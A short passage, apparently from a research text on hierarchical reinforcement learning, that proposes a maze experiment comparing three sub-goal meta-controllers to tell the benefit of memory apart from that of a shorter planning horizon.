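A maze experiment could separate these effects by training three meta-controllers on the same sub-goal labels, with the same sub-policies. The first would keep each sub-goal until the agent completed it. The second would choose a sub-goal before every move, using only the current cell as input. The third would also choose before every move, but with its previous sub-goal as an extra input. If the third did as well as the first and the second did worse, memory would explain the benefit better than a shorter horizon. The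 third would need some training on its own earlier choices, as in Thought Cloning, or it might learn to repeat a wrong sub-goal indefinitely.
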